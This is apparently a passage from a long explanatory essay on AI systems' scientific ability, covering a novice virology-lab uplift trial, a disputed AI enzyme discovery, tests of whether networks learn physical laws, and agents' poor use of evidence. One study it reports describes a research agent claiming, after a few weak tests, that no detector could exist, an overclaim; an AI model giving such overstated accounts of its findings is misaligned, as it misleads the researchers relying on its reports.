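None of the networks beat this rule, even though by design it cannot predict an interaction between two genes, which is what biologists would most like to know about. When a test involved a gene not altered in the training data, the networks did not consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a forecast that every change has the average effect.

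Most of the data came from undisturbed cells, which may explain the failure. Such data show which genes rise and fall together, but this can happen because a third gene controls both, in which case switching one off does nothing to the other. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on undisturbed cells helped their linear model only slightly, while data from deliberate changes to genes helped it more. Henry Miller and colleagues replied later in 2025 that the usual scores favour the average forecast, because most genes barely respond to any one change. They found that some networks beat the average forecast when the scores gave more weight to the genes that do respond. The networks may therefore have learned more than the first comparison showed. Even so, a large model trained on a lot of biological data can still predict less accurately than a rule that simply adds effects together,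 and researchers found this out only by testing against that rule.

### A trial with novices

Written tests of laboratory knowledge are a poor guide to how much a model helps someone do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks from a virology workflow. At the time, leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

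Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and more than a doubling. People with language models also got further through the work. A larger share of them completed the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

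Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique or the look of healthy cells, may be easier to pick up from a demonstration than from text. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

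The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Of the people without language models, 55% managed to grow cells, as did 69% of those with them. The planners had expected this task to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA went badly, partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. A textbook or a database could have corrected these mistakes in explicit knowledge. So the planners overestimated how much a lack of unwritten skill would hinder people in this trial and underestimated the effect of ordinary errors.

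The participants were also beginners, who often couldn't tell a bad answer from a good one or didn't know what to ask next. Two fifths of those with access to language models never uploaded a photograph of their work. An experienced biologist might have got far more out of the same models. The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. It is therefore better evidence of a gap between how well models do on written tests and how much they help in practice than of how wide that gap is now.

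### Who discovered the enzyme system

If knowledge is missing from the literature, it can be hard to tell whether a model discovered something or was only the first to announce it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) credits the finding to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, which would take an expert weeks or months.

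The enzymes were reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short, repeated DNA sequences beside the genes for a known reverse transcriptase and an unidentified protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART and says initial experiments suggest that it may be programmable, like CRISPR. ART's function is still unknown, and Anthropic announced it with a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed.

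Even by the company's account, people did much of the work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is only the repeats and the additional protein. Human scientists ran all the laboratory experiments.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how his team had been sharing its research with Claude and found that Anthropic's result matched its own. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports Mestre's account that he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the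 RNA molecules that go with them more than a year before the announcement. The group had used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found for itself. Over three years of working with Claude, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and he worries that later models were trained on them.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to those conversations. This doesn't contradict Mestre's claim to have seen the enzymes first, because he had not published. The two sides disagree about whether his work reached the agents, and outsiders can't easily check the company's training records.

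An independent rediscovery is quite plausible, because the repeats are in the sequence data and a search of 200,000 genes could find them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says a Stanford team had also independently described a comparable but distinct system. But a hint in the training data could have helped an agent decide which of thousands of oddities deserved attention, and that choice was much of the achievement.

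Anthropic could test for such a hint by asking the same model, without any tools, what lies next to this enzyme's gene. If the model described the repeats, it had learned of them in training. If it could not, that would be only weak evidence of independence, since a model can fail to recall something that still affects its choices. The agents' full logs would be more informative.

Credit for the finding is easier to assign part by part. Other scientists produced the data and identified the enzyme. Mestre's group in Copenhagen apparently saw the wider system first, and Anthropic's agents found it much faster and led to its publication. Nobody has yet explained what the system does. If Mestre's dates are right, the Copenhagen group knew about it well before anyone else could have read about it.

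### What could supply the missing knowledge

Automated laboratories would let AI systems learn from their own experiments. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes and interpreting the X-ray measurements. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought the software had often mistaken a known compound for a new one whose atoms would be arranged more regularly. The robots had mixed and heated powders around the clock, but interpreting the results required an experienced chemist.

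Automation works better when the result is a number. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of producing one test protein by 40%. An instrument measured how much protein each mixture had made, which gave the model a reliable signal to learn from. The experiment belongs to a narrow class in which thousands of small reactions run side by side and the goal is already known.

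To automate an experiment, scientists also have to write down some of their tacit knowledge. A robot can't follow an instruction to mix gently, so somebody has to specify the speed and duration. For now, this only captures knowledge about procedures that robots can carry out. People still do the experiments in Anthropic's new laboratory, though The Insider reports that the company is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement.

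Shared raw data could help sooner, because the experiments have already been done. A paper reports the few measurements that support its argument, while the laboratory's files also contain failed runs and odd readings. Models are getting better at reading such files. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw output of two instruments that chemists use to confirm what a compound is and how pure it is. One file was in an undocumented format, which the model worked out without help. It put the sample's purity at 96.4%, close to the contract laboratory's figure of 96.33%. It also proposed a way to check four ambiguous peaks, and the laboratory had independently run the same check. This was one routine sample, and confirming an expected structure is easier than working out an unknown one. GPT-5 did badly at the harder task in 2025.

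Scientists have to be willing to share, however. The Copenhagen dispute gives them a reason not to, and Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude. Gathering the data is also laborious. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI*, the Cambridge physicist Miles Cranmer points out that nobody can collect the spectra of stars by scraping websites, the way AI companies collect text. Astronomy has an advantage because much of its data is public. Cranmer's initiative, Polymathic AI, put astronomical observations into a uniform format and released them. It also released a collection of physics simulations.

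Recordings of people at work might capture what practitioners don't know they are doing. A film of a working TEA laser would have shown the short wires, even though the builders could not have explained them. A viewer would still have had to pick out the wires from everything else in the picture, which would require films of failed lasers as well as working ones. Most instructional videos show only a successful run. Film also leaves out touch and smell and conveys little of a community's standards.

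Scientists can run simulations quickly and at little expense when they know the governing equations. Cranmer plans to train a model on simulations until it has learned most of the physics, then adjust it with a few real experiments. He wants to do this because machine learning does badly with few examples or with cases unlike its training data. The approach suits fluids and stars much better than living cells, because nobody has a complete set of equations for a cell, and a model trained on a faulty simulation will learn its faults.

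Training on one science may also help with others. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* describes preliminary work led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on protein-folding questions improved its spatial, scientific and general reasoning. If the result holds up, training on fields with plenty of data could improve models' work in fields with little, though general reasoning can't replace missing measurements.

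### How far better choices can make up for slow experiments

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considered what a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve and listed several limits on how much intelligence alone can speed up progress. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, can learn only what their accelerators allow. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and institutions slow things down, and physical laws set absolute limits. He therefore expected AI to speed up biology about tenfold, rather than a hundredfold or more, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

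A tenfold acceleration is still enormous, and Amodei defends it by arguing that clever researchers find ways around delays. For example, they might use cells to answer a question that biologists had always studied in animals. His favourite example is CRISPR. Biologists noticed its repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn the system into a general tool for editing genes. He thinks much of that time passed because nobody had yet had the idea. Biologists also spent some of it finding out what CRISPR does in nature, which required experiments with bacteria and viruses. In late 2026, ART was roughly where CRISPR had been in the 1980s, a pattern of repeats with no known function, although biologists now have a much better idea of what to test for.

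Suppose a project tests one design per round, each design takes four weeks to produce and four weeks to test in the laboratory, and the project ends at the first success. It will need eight rounds on average if one design in eight succeeds, and about three if about one in three does. The table also shows the results when design takes two days.

| What changes | Average rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
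|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Faster design | 8 | 4.3 | 34 |
| Better choice of design | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Both | 3 | 4.3 | 13 |

Faster design alone can at most halve the total time, because the laboratory work remains. Better choices can save much more, since each failed experiment the team avoids saves laboratory time as well as design time.

In protein design, Anthropic reports that between 22% and 35% of Claude's designs bound to their targets, depending on the set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in typical campaigns. Outside companies tested the designs, so these rates are fairly trustworthy. The comparison is less reliable, because the typical figure comes from a mixture of other targets and many of Claude's targets were well-studied benchmarks. For one target, a protein called RBX1, 40% of one model's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in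 a competition.

But protein designers test dozens of designs at once. If each of 30 independent designs has a one-in-eight chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (7/8)³⁰, or 98%. A higher hit rate would save money and might produce a stronger binder, but it would hardly shorten the time to a first success. For the hardest targets, even a large batch may not help. For example, none of Claude's 90 designs against one bacterial protein was shown to bind to it.

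Better choices of experiments save the most time where scientists can't run many at once, as with long animal studies, clinical trials or space telescopes. There is less evidence that AI can choose well in those cases, and the SciPredict results are discouraging because the models failed to identify which outcomes they could predict. A laboratory might do better to have experts judge whether a result is predictable and use models to suggest what it will be.

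Some laboratory delays come mainly from queues rather than from physics or biology. In Anthropic's chemistry example, the contract laboratory needed a few minutes for each instrument run and about two minutes of hands-on processing for a typical spectrum, yet it delivered its finished report four days after the first measurement. Claude did the analysis and report in less than half an hour. Most of the four days was time in a queue, which software can shorten. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the delays in drug development come from policy and operations.

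The speed of experiments limits how soon we can expect new cures more than how soon we can expect AI systems to understand the science. Specialists also have to wait for cells to grow and trials to finish, so an AI system can know what they know without faster experiments. To do so, it needs their results when they get them, including the failures, and enough contact with laboratory work to learn why they believe some results and ignore others.

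## Whether right answers rest on a right model of the subject

Specialists can often predict what will happen in a case nobody has tried, because they know the mechanism behind the familiar cases. An AI system might instead have learned many special rules, each of which works only in one part of the subject. Either kind of knowledge would give the same answers to most familiar questions, so a good score on them isn't always enough to tell which kind a system has.

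Astronomy shows the difference. Venus returns to almost the same place in the sky every eight years, and Babylonian astronomers used tables of such cycles to predict where the planets would appear. Johannes Kepler did better in the early 17th century by showing that planets move in ellipses. But neither the tables nor the ellipses can tell anyone what happens when a new force acts, for example when a star passes close by or a spacecraft fires its engine. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation can:

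*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The force *F* depends on the two masses and the distance *r* between them, and *G* is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this one equation yields Kepler's ellipses and also describes tides and the motion of comets and spacecraft.

### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law by itself. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays put.

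They then examined the network's *inductive bias*, which is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another. Any small set of examples fits many different rules, so the way a network extrapolates from a few examples reveals what it has already learned. The probe had four steps:

1. They made 100 small datasets. Each attached a number to points on various orbits, and the number depended in a simple way on the planet's state (the masses, relative position and velocity).
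2. They trained a separate copy of the orbit network on each dataset.
3. Each copy predicted the number for other orbits.
4. They checked whether orbits in similar states received similar predictions across the 100 copies.

A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's variables would do well on this test, but the orbit network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

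Next they trained the network to predict the force on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law the predictions implied. The program found a different law for each of five samples of the predictions. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance, and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). These formulas were the program's best attempts to fit predictions that followed no simple law, and the network did not contain them. When the program worked from the predictions of a crude method that looked up the two most similar cases by their true state, it found Newton's law every time.

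A light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit, so the orbit doesn't reveal the planet's mass. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues supplied two true forces from each test system. Anyone who knows the law can calculate the other forces from those. For example, if the force is 9 units at distance 2, it must be 4 units at distance 3, because force times distance squared is always 36.

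A smaller version of the experiment tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labeled only "outcome", and had to predict the other outcomes. Anyone who guessed that the outcome was gravitational force could complete the table, because the force multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is the same at every position. In the sample prompt, the planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has an outcome of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a product of 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance of the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), gives the outcome there, 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Newton's law must have appeared thousands of times in the models' training data, yet most of their results were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence even about these models.

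Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn roughly as much about a subject as their training task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next move in lists of moves, until nearly all the moves they proposed were legal. When they then trained a network to output the board itself, it often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. What the networks learned still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained to predict moves could tell which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training.

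### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the orbit network's failure on how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each a random initial code, so when training began, the codes for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones. The network had to learn the geometry of space from data, and it learned distances too roughly to have much chance of finding a law that depends on them.

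Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. They then used a *linear probe*, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The scores below are R² values, where 1 means a perfect estimate.

| Past positions available to the network | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
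|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network had learned Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve. With two, it had learned something closer to Newton's. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The network can get the first two terms directly from its input, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which comes from the force.

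The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions because it averaged out the noise over 100 positions. Anyone who chose between the two networks on accuracy alone would have picked the one that represented force less well.

This reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent a force, so the original failure is weaker evidence about neural networks in general than it first seemed. But the researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics works that way. They also gave every system the same central mass, which made the force easier to learn. And a probe can show only that a quantity is present in the network, not that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested. Liu and colleagues expect that only a force-based network could handle situations quite unlike its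 training data, but they call this speculation.

### Other evidence from inside models

Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing a network's internal activity and observing how its output changes. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello moves and found they could read the state of the board from its activity. When they altered the activity to represent a different board, the network proposed moves that were legal on that board. So the network was using its representation of the board to choose moves. This finding is compatible with the later Othello results, since a network can use a representation for the task it trained on and still fail to apply it to a new one.

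The clearest case of a general rule inside a network comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2023 analysed a small transformer that did addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. They had trained it on 30% of the possible sums. At first it memorised those and got the others wrong. After much longer training it got nearly all the others right by turning the numbers into angles and combining the angles. Its score on the training sums was perfect both before and after it learned this general method.

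Large language models also contain some organised knowledge. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2 models as the models processed the places' names. A map like this is more than a list of separate facts about cities, though it is far from a causal law. Vafa and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies that found evidence of special rules. One studied an Othello network and the other studied language models doing arithmetic, and both found collections of rules of thumb where a single procedure would have been enough.

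Looking for a scientific theory inside a leading model is much harder. These models are vastly larger than Nanda's, and a probe can find only what researchers know to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they knew the formula for gravity before they searched for it. Nobody could search a model in the same way for the correct theory of high-temperature superconductivity, because physicists don't agree on what that theory is.

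### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Another way to test for a missing model is to check whether a system can use the concepts it can define. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question will expose the mistake. If language models misunderstand things in other ways, they can pass the exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this a *potemkin*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

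The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The table gives the error rates on these three tasks for concepts the model had defined correctly.

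| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double these figures for classification, because random guessing would get half of those questions right. The overall rate on that scale is 55%, which is the result a model would get if it guessed at random on 55% of the questions and answered the rest correctly.

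Some of the errors may have little to do with the concepts. In game theory, a model might have to write a table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, which is fiddly even for someone who knows what Pareto optimality is. Two of the seven models failed every such task. In psychology, models had to say whether the writers of Reddit posts showed particular biases, and the official answer was the majority view of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better where the answers were clear-cut, getting only 9% of the game theory classifications wrong.

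In a test whose results are harder to explain away, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. But reasoning models were not clearly better when grading their own answers to related questions. DeepSeek-R1 gave an inconsistent grade 25% of the time, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length.

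The biggest gap in the study is that it has no human scores. Mancoridis and colleagues judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and they give examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The post's author still guesses that people would do better than the models. (The post understates the models' errors by halving all three columns, when only the classification figures had been doubled.)

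Since the 1990s, many physics teachers have used the Force Concept Inventory, a set of everyday questions about motion that require no calculation. Students who can recite Newton's third law, that two bodies exert equal forces on each other, often answer that in a collision a heavy truck pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes on the truck. So people, too, can state a law correctly and misapply it. But these students are beginners, and a forecast about research frontiers has to compare AI models with specialists.

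The models in the study are also old, and nobody seems to have published a replication with 2026 models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in models that could explain perfectly how to compare two decimal numbers but could not do it reliably. It attributes the failure to language models developing separate pathways for describing a procedure and for carrying it out. If so, newer models may make fewer such errors because training on checkable answers rewards carrying out the procedure, but that training would not by itself connect the two pathways.

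### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

The new mathematical results and the rising scores on unpublished physics problems are evidence that right answers can rest on a right model of the subject, because an AI system with only rules for familiar questions should do badly on both. But those problems are still based on the mathematics and physics in the training data. Researchers can make a harder test by inventing a world with different laws.

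*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such worlds. In one, the force between particles periodically reverses, and others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. An AI agent places particles in the world, gets slightly noisy measurements of their paths, and can repeat this several times. It then submits an explanation of the law and a program that predicts new paths. The agent passes if its predictions are within 10% by the benchmark's measure of error and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 from a language model that follows a physicist's marking guide.

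Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 26% of its attempts and solved half the worlds at least once in five tries. GPT-5.5 passed on 22%, while its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed on less than 1%. Models can sometimes work out a law that differs from the one they learned, and this ability improved quickly. Wiemann and colleagues caution that the worlds are unusual but not truly novel, because physicists designed them using textbook ideas such as screened forces.

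GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models on prediction, but its explanations averaged 0.59, about the same as Claude's 0.61. After four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Claude's explanations kept improving with more rounds. Both models failed on the worlds with hidden structure, mostly because they ran too few experiments, for example by measuring at too few moments to notice that a force changed over time.

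*TempoBench* (2025) finds a similar split between following a system and explaining it. Leading models got between 75% and 96% of the steps right when simulating a system's behaviour, but were much worse at isolating the causes of an outcome. When models that don't reason at length got a cause wrong, they nearly always included unnecessary conditions. Models that reasoned at length did better on some measures, largely by simulating one alternative after another.

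Agents do worse still when nobody tells them that the laws have changed. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 12 models explore simulated rooms with balls and boxes, where one law of physics was different. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in seven of 42 explorations (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told Astra to look for a law and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 (28.6%), but chance could account for the difference.

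Nearly all of Astra's reports had good experimental support, but only 19% stated the law correctly. In one room, it correctly showed that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but it did not establish the full law because it didn't find out how the force varied with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

### What would tell a general model from special rules

Astra did better in a room where balls changed colour when they collided. When a red ball hit a blue one, the red ball turned blue and the blue ball turned red. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each was flipping to the other colour, and more collisions between red and blue could not show which. So Astra made two red balls collide. They would have turned blue if each ball flipped, but they stayed red, which fits an exchange.

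An examiner can test a model in the same way, by choosing cases in which a general law and a set of special rules give different answers. One method is to change the law of gravity, which makes special rules about real planets useless. If gravity weakened with distance as 1/*r*ⁿ, with *n* below 3, a planet on a nearly circular orbit would travel about 360°/√(3 − *n*) around the sun from one closest approach to the next. For *n* = 2 this is 360°, so the orbit closes. For *n* = 2.5 it is 509°, and the orbit traces a rosette. The examiner can pick any value of *n*, add a little friction or a second sun, and compare the model's answers with a simulation.

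Combinations of familiar facts also make good tests. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often a model gets two steps right separately but fails to combine them. For example, a model may know who wrote a book and when that person was born, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. In science, 20 conditions that affect an experiment form 1,140 triples, few of which the literature will discuss. Suppose a model predicts the effect of a single condition correctly 95% of the time, and a known law governs how the effects combine. If the model applies the law correctly and its errors are independent, it should get about 86% of the triples right (0.95³). A score near that would be good evidence that it has a general model of the subject. If it got 86% of the well-known triples right but only 40% of the others, it would probably be relying on special-case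 rules.

Both methods need a known law to check answers against. At a research frontier there may be none, but an examiner can still check whether a model's answers agree with one another. Orbits, forces and escape speeds all depend on the same law of gravity, so a model that applies one general law, even a wrong one, will give answers that are consistent with one another. The orbit network's predictions implied a different law in each sample. For high-temperature superconductors, physicists could ask a model to assume one of the rival mechanisms and predict the effects of pressure, magnetic fields and changes in composition. They could ask in separate sessions and vary the wording, then calculate whether a single version of that mechanism could produce all the predictions. They could do this without knowing whether the mechanism is correct.

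## Judging evidence, choosing questions and forming new concepts

Besides solving problems they are given, specialists decide how far a surprising result should change their minds and which questions deserve years of work. Occasionally they form a concept that reorganises a field. In the 1960s, for example, geologists came to accept that Earth's surface consists of moving plates, a single idea that explained earthquake zones, mountain ranges and matching fossils on distant continents.

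### What agents do with evidence

Chemistry students learn to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents. If hydrochloric acid produces a white solid, the solution may contain silver or lead. Hot water dissolves lead chloride but not silver chloride, so a student who suspects silver should heat the mixture and drop the idea if the solid dissolves.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents this kind of task in a simulated laboratory, along with tasks from seven other domains. Two of these also required the agents to form and test hypotheses, in one case to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra and in the other to work out a hidden network of resistors from measurements. A third involved planning a chemical synthesis. The other four were mostly procedural, such as running a molecular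 simulation or an atomic force microscope.

The team did more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, testing each model with two agent designs. In one, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, and in the other it calls tools through a structured interface.

To study the reasoning, the researchers took a sample of runs in which the agents had written down their thinking. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, then linked related steps and searched the resulting diagrams for good and bad patterns. On 25 runs, the model's labels matched those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another.

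| Pattern in the agent's written reasoning | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Gathered a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Formed a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Revised a belief because a result refuted it | 26% |
| Used several independent tests on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of runs in which an agent left at least one result unused, not the share of results ignored. This was most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where agents did best, and least common in those that required hypotheses (60%). Someone following a set procedure can often succeed without using every intermediate result, but identifying an unknown ion depends on them. On the broadest versions of the ion and spectroscopy tasks, even the best combination of model and design scored below 60%.

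The language model mattered far more than the agent design. Ríos-García and colleagues used separate questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then built a statistical model to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the statistical model explained, the task and its breadth for 30.1%, and agent design for only 1.5%. But these shares depend on what the team compared. The language models ranged from one released in 2024 to a much stronger one from late 2025, while both agent designs were simple loops. A more elaborate design can matter a lot. For example, physics-intern more than doubled Kimi K2.6's score on unpublished physics problems.

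Examples of good reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers started some runs with steps from an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps were enough to improve results in the procedural tasks, but in the ion, spectroscopy and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. This is a serious problem when there is no other way to check a result, but less so when a laboratory or the proof checker Lean can confirm it. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record, since a model may use a result without mentioning it. It would help to have the same figures for human chemists.

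The three models are now old, and a recent case in historical research suggests that newer ones can combine several kinds of evidence. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. The drawings followed a common route from Montreal to Fort William, so the route alone didn't identify the artist. The model named a French aristocrat and found a travel journal of his that a 2014 dissertation had cited. Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting and the travel descriptions. We can't tell from one success how often the model would be right.

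### Giving up ideas too early

Agents can also abandon a belief too readily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new tabular data differ from a model's training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

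The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered.

The agents' problems came after their initial ideas, which the graders found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. In the project on tables, the agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

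A simple calculation shows why a weak test should not settle much. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and a test gives a false positive 5% of the time but would detect a real effect only 30% of the time. After a negative result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

If the test would detect a real effect 90% of the time, the probability that the hypothesis is true despite a negative result falls to about 10%. A researcher who rejected six such hypotheses after using the weaker test should expect two or three of them to be true.

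The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train better agents, but they can't tell whether the reviewer recognises good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

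The team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent program. This agent found more realistic data, but its tests were also too weak and it also contributed nothing new, so these failures weren't limited to one model or agent program. Still, two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this bias. The team did not have access to Anthropic's strongest model for this work.

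### Who chooses the questions

People supplied the question in both projects, as they have in most of AI's successes in theoretical physics. But the models have become very good at solving the problems they are given. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished problems that take leading physicists about a day each. In September the best models solved about 60% of them, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%.

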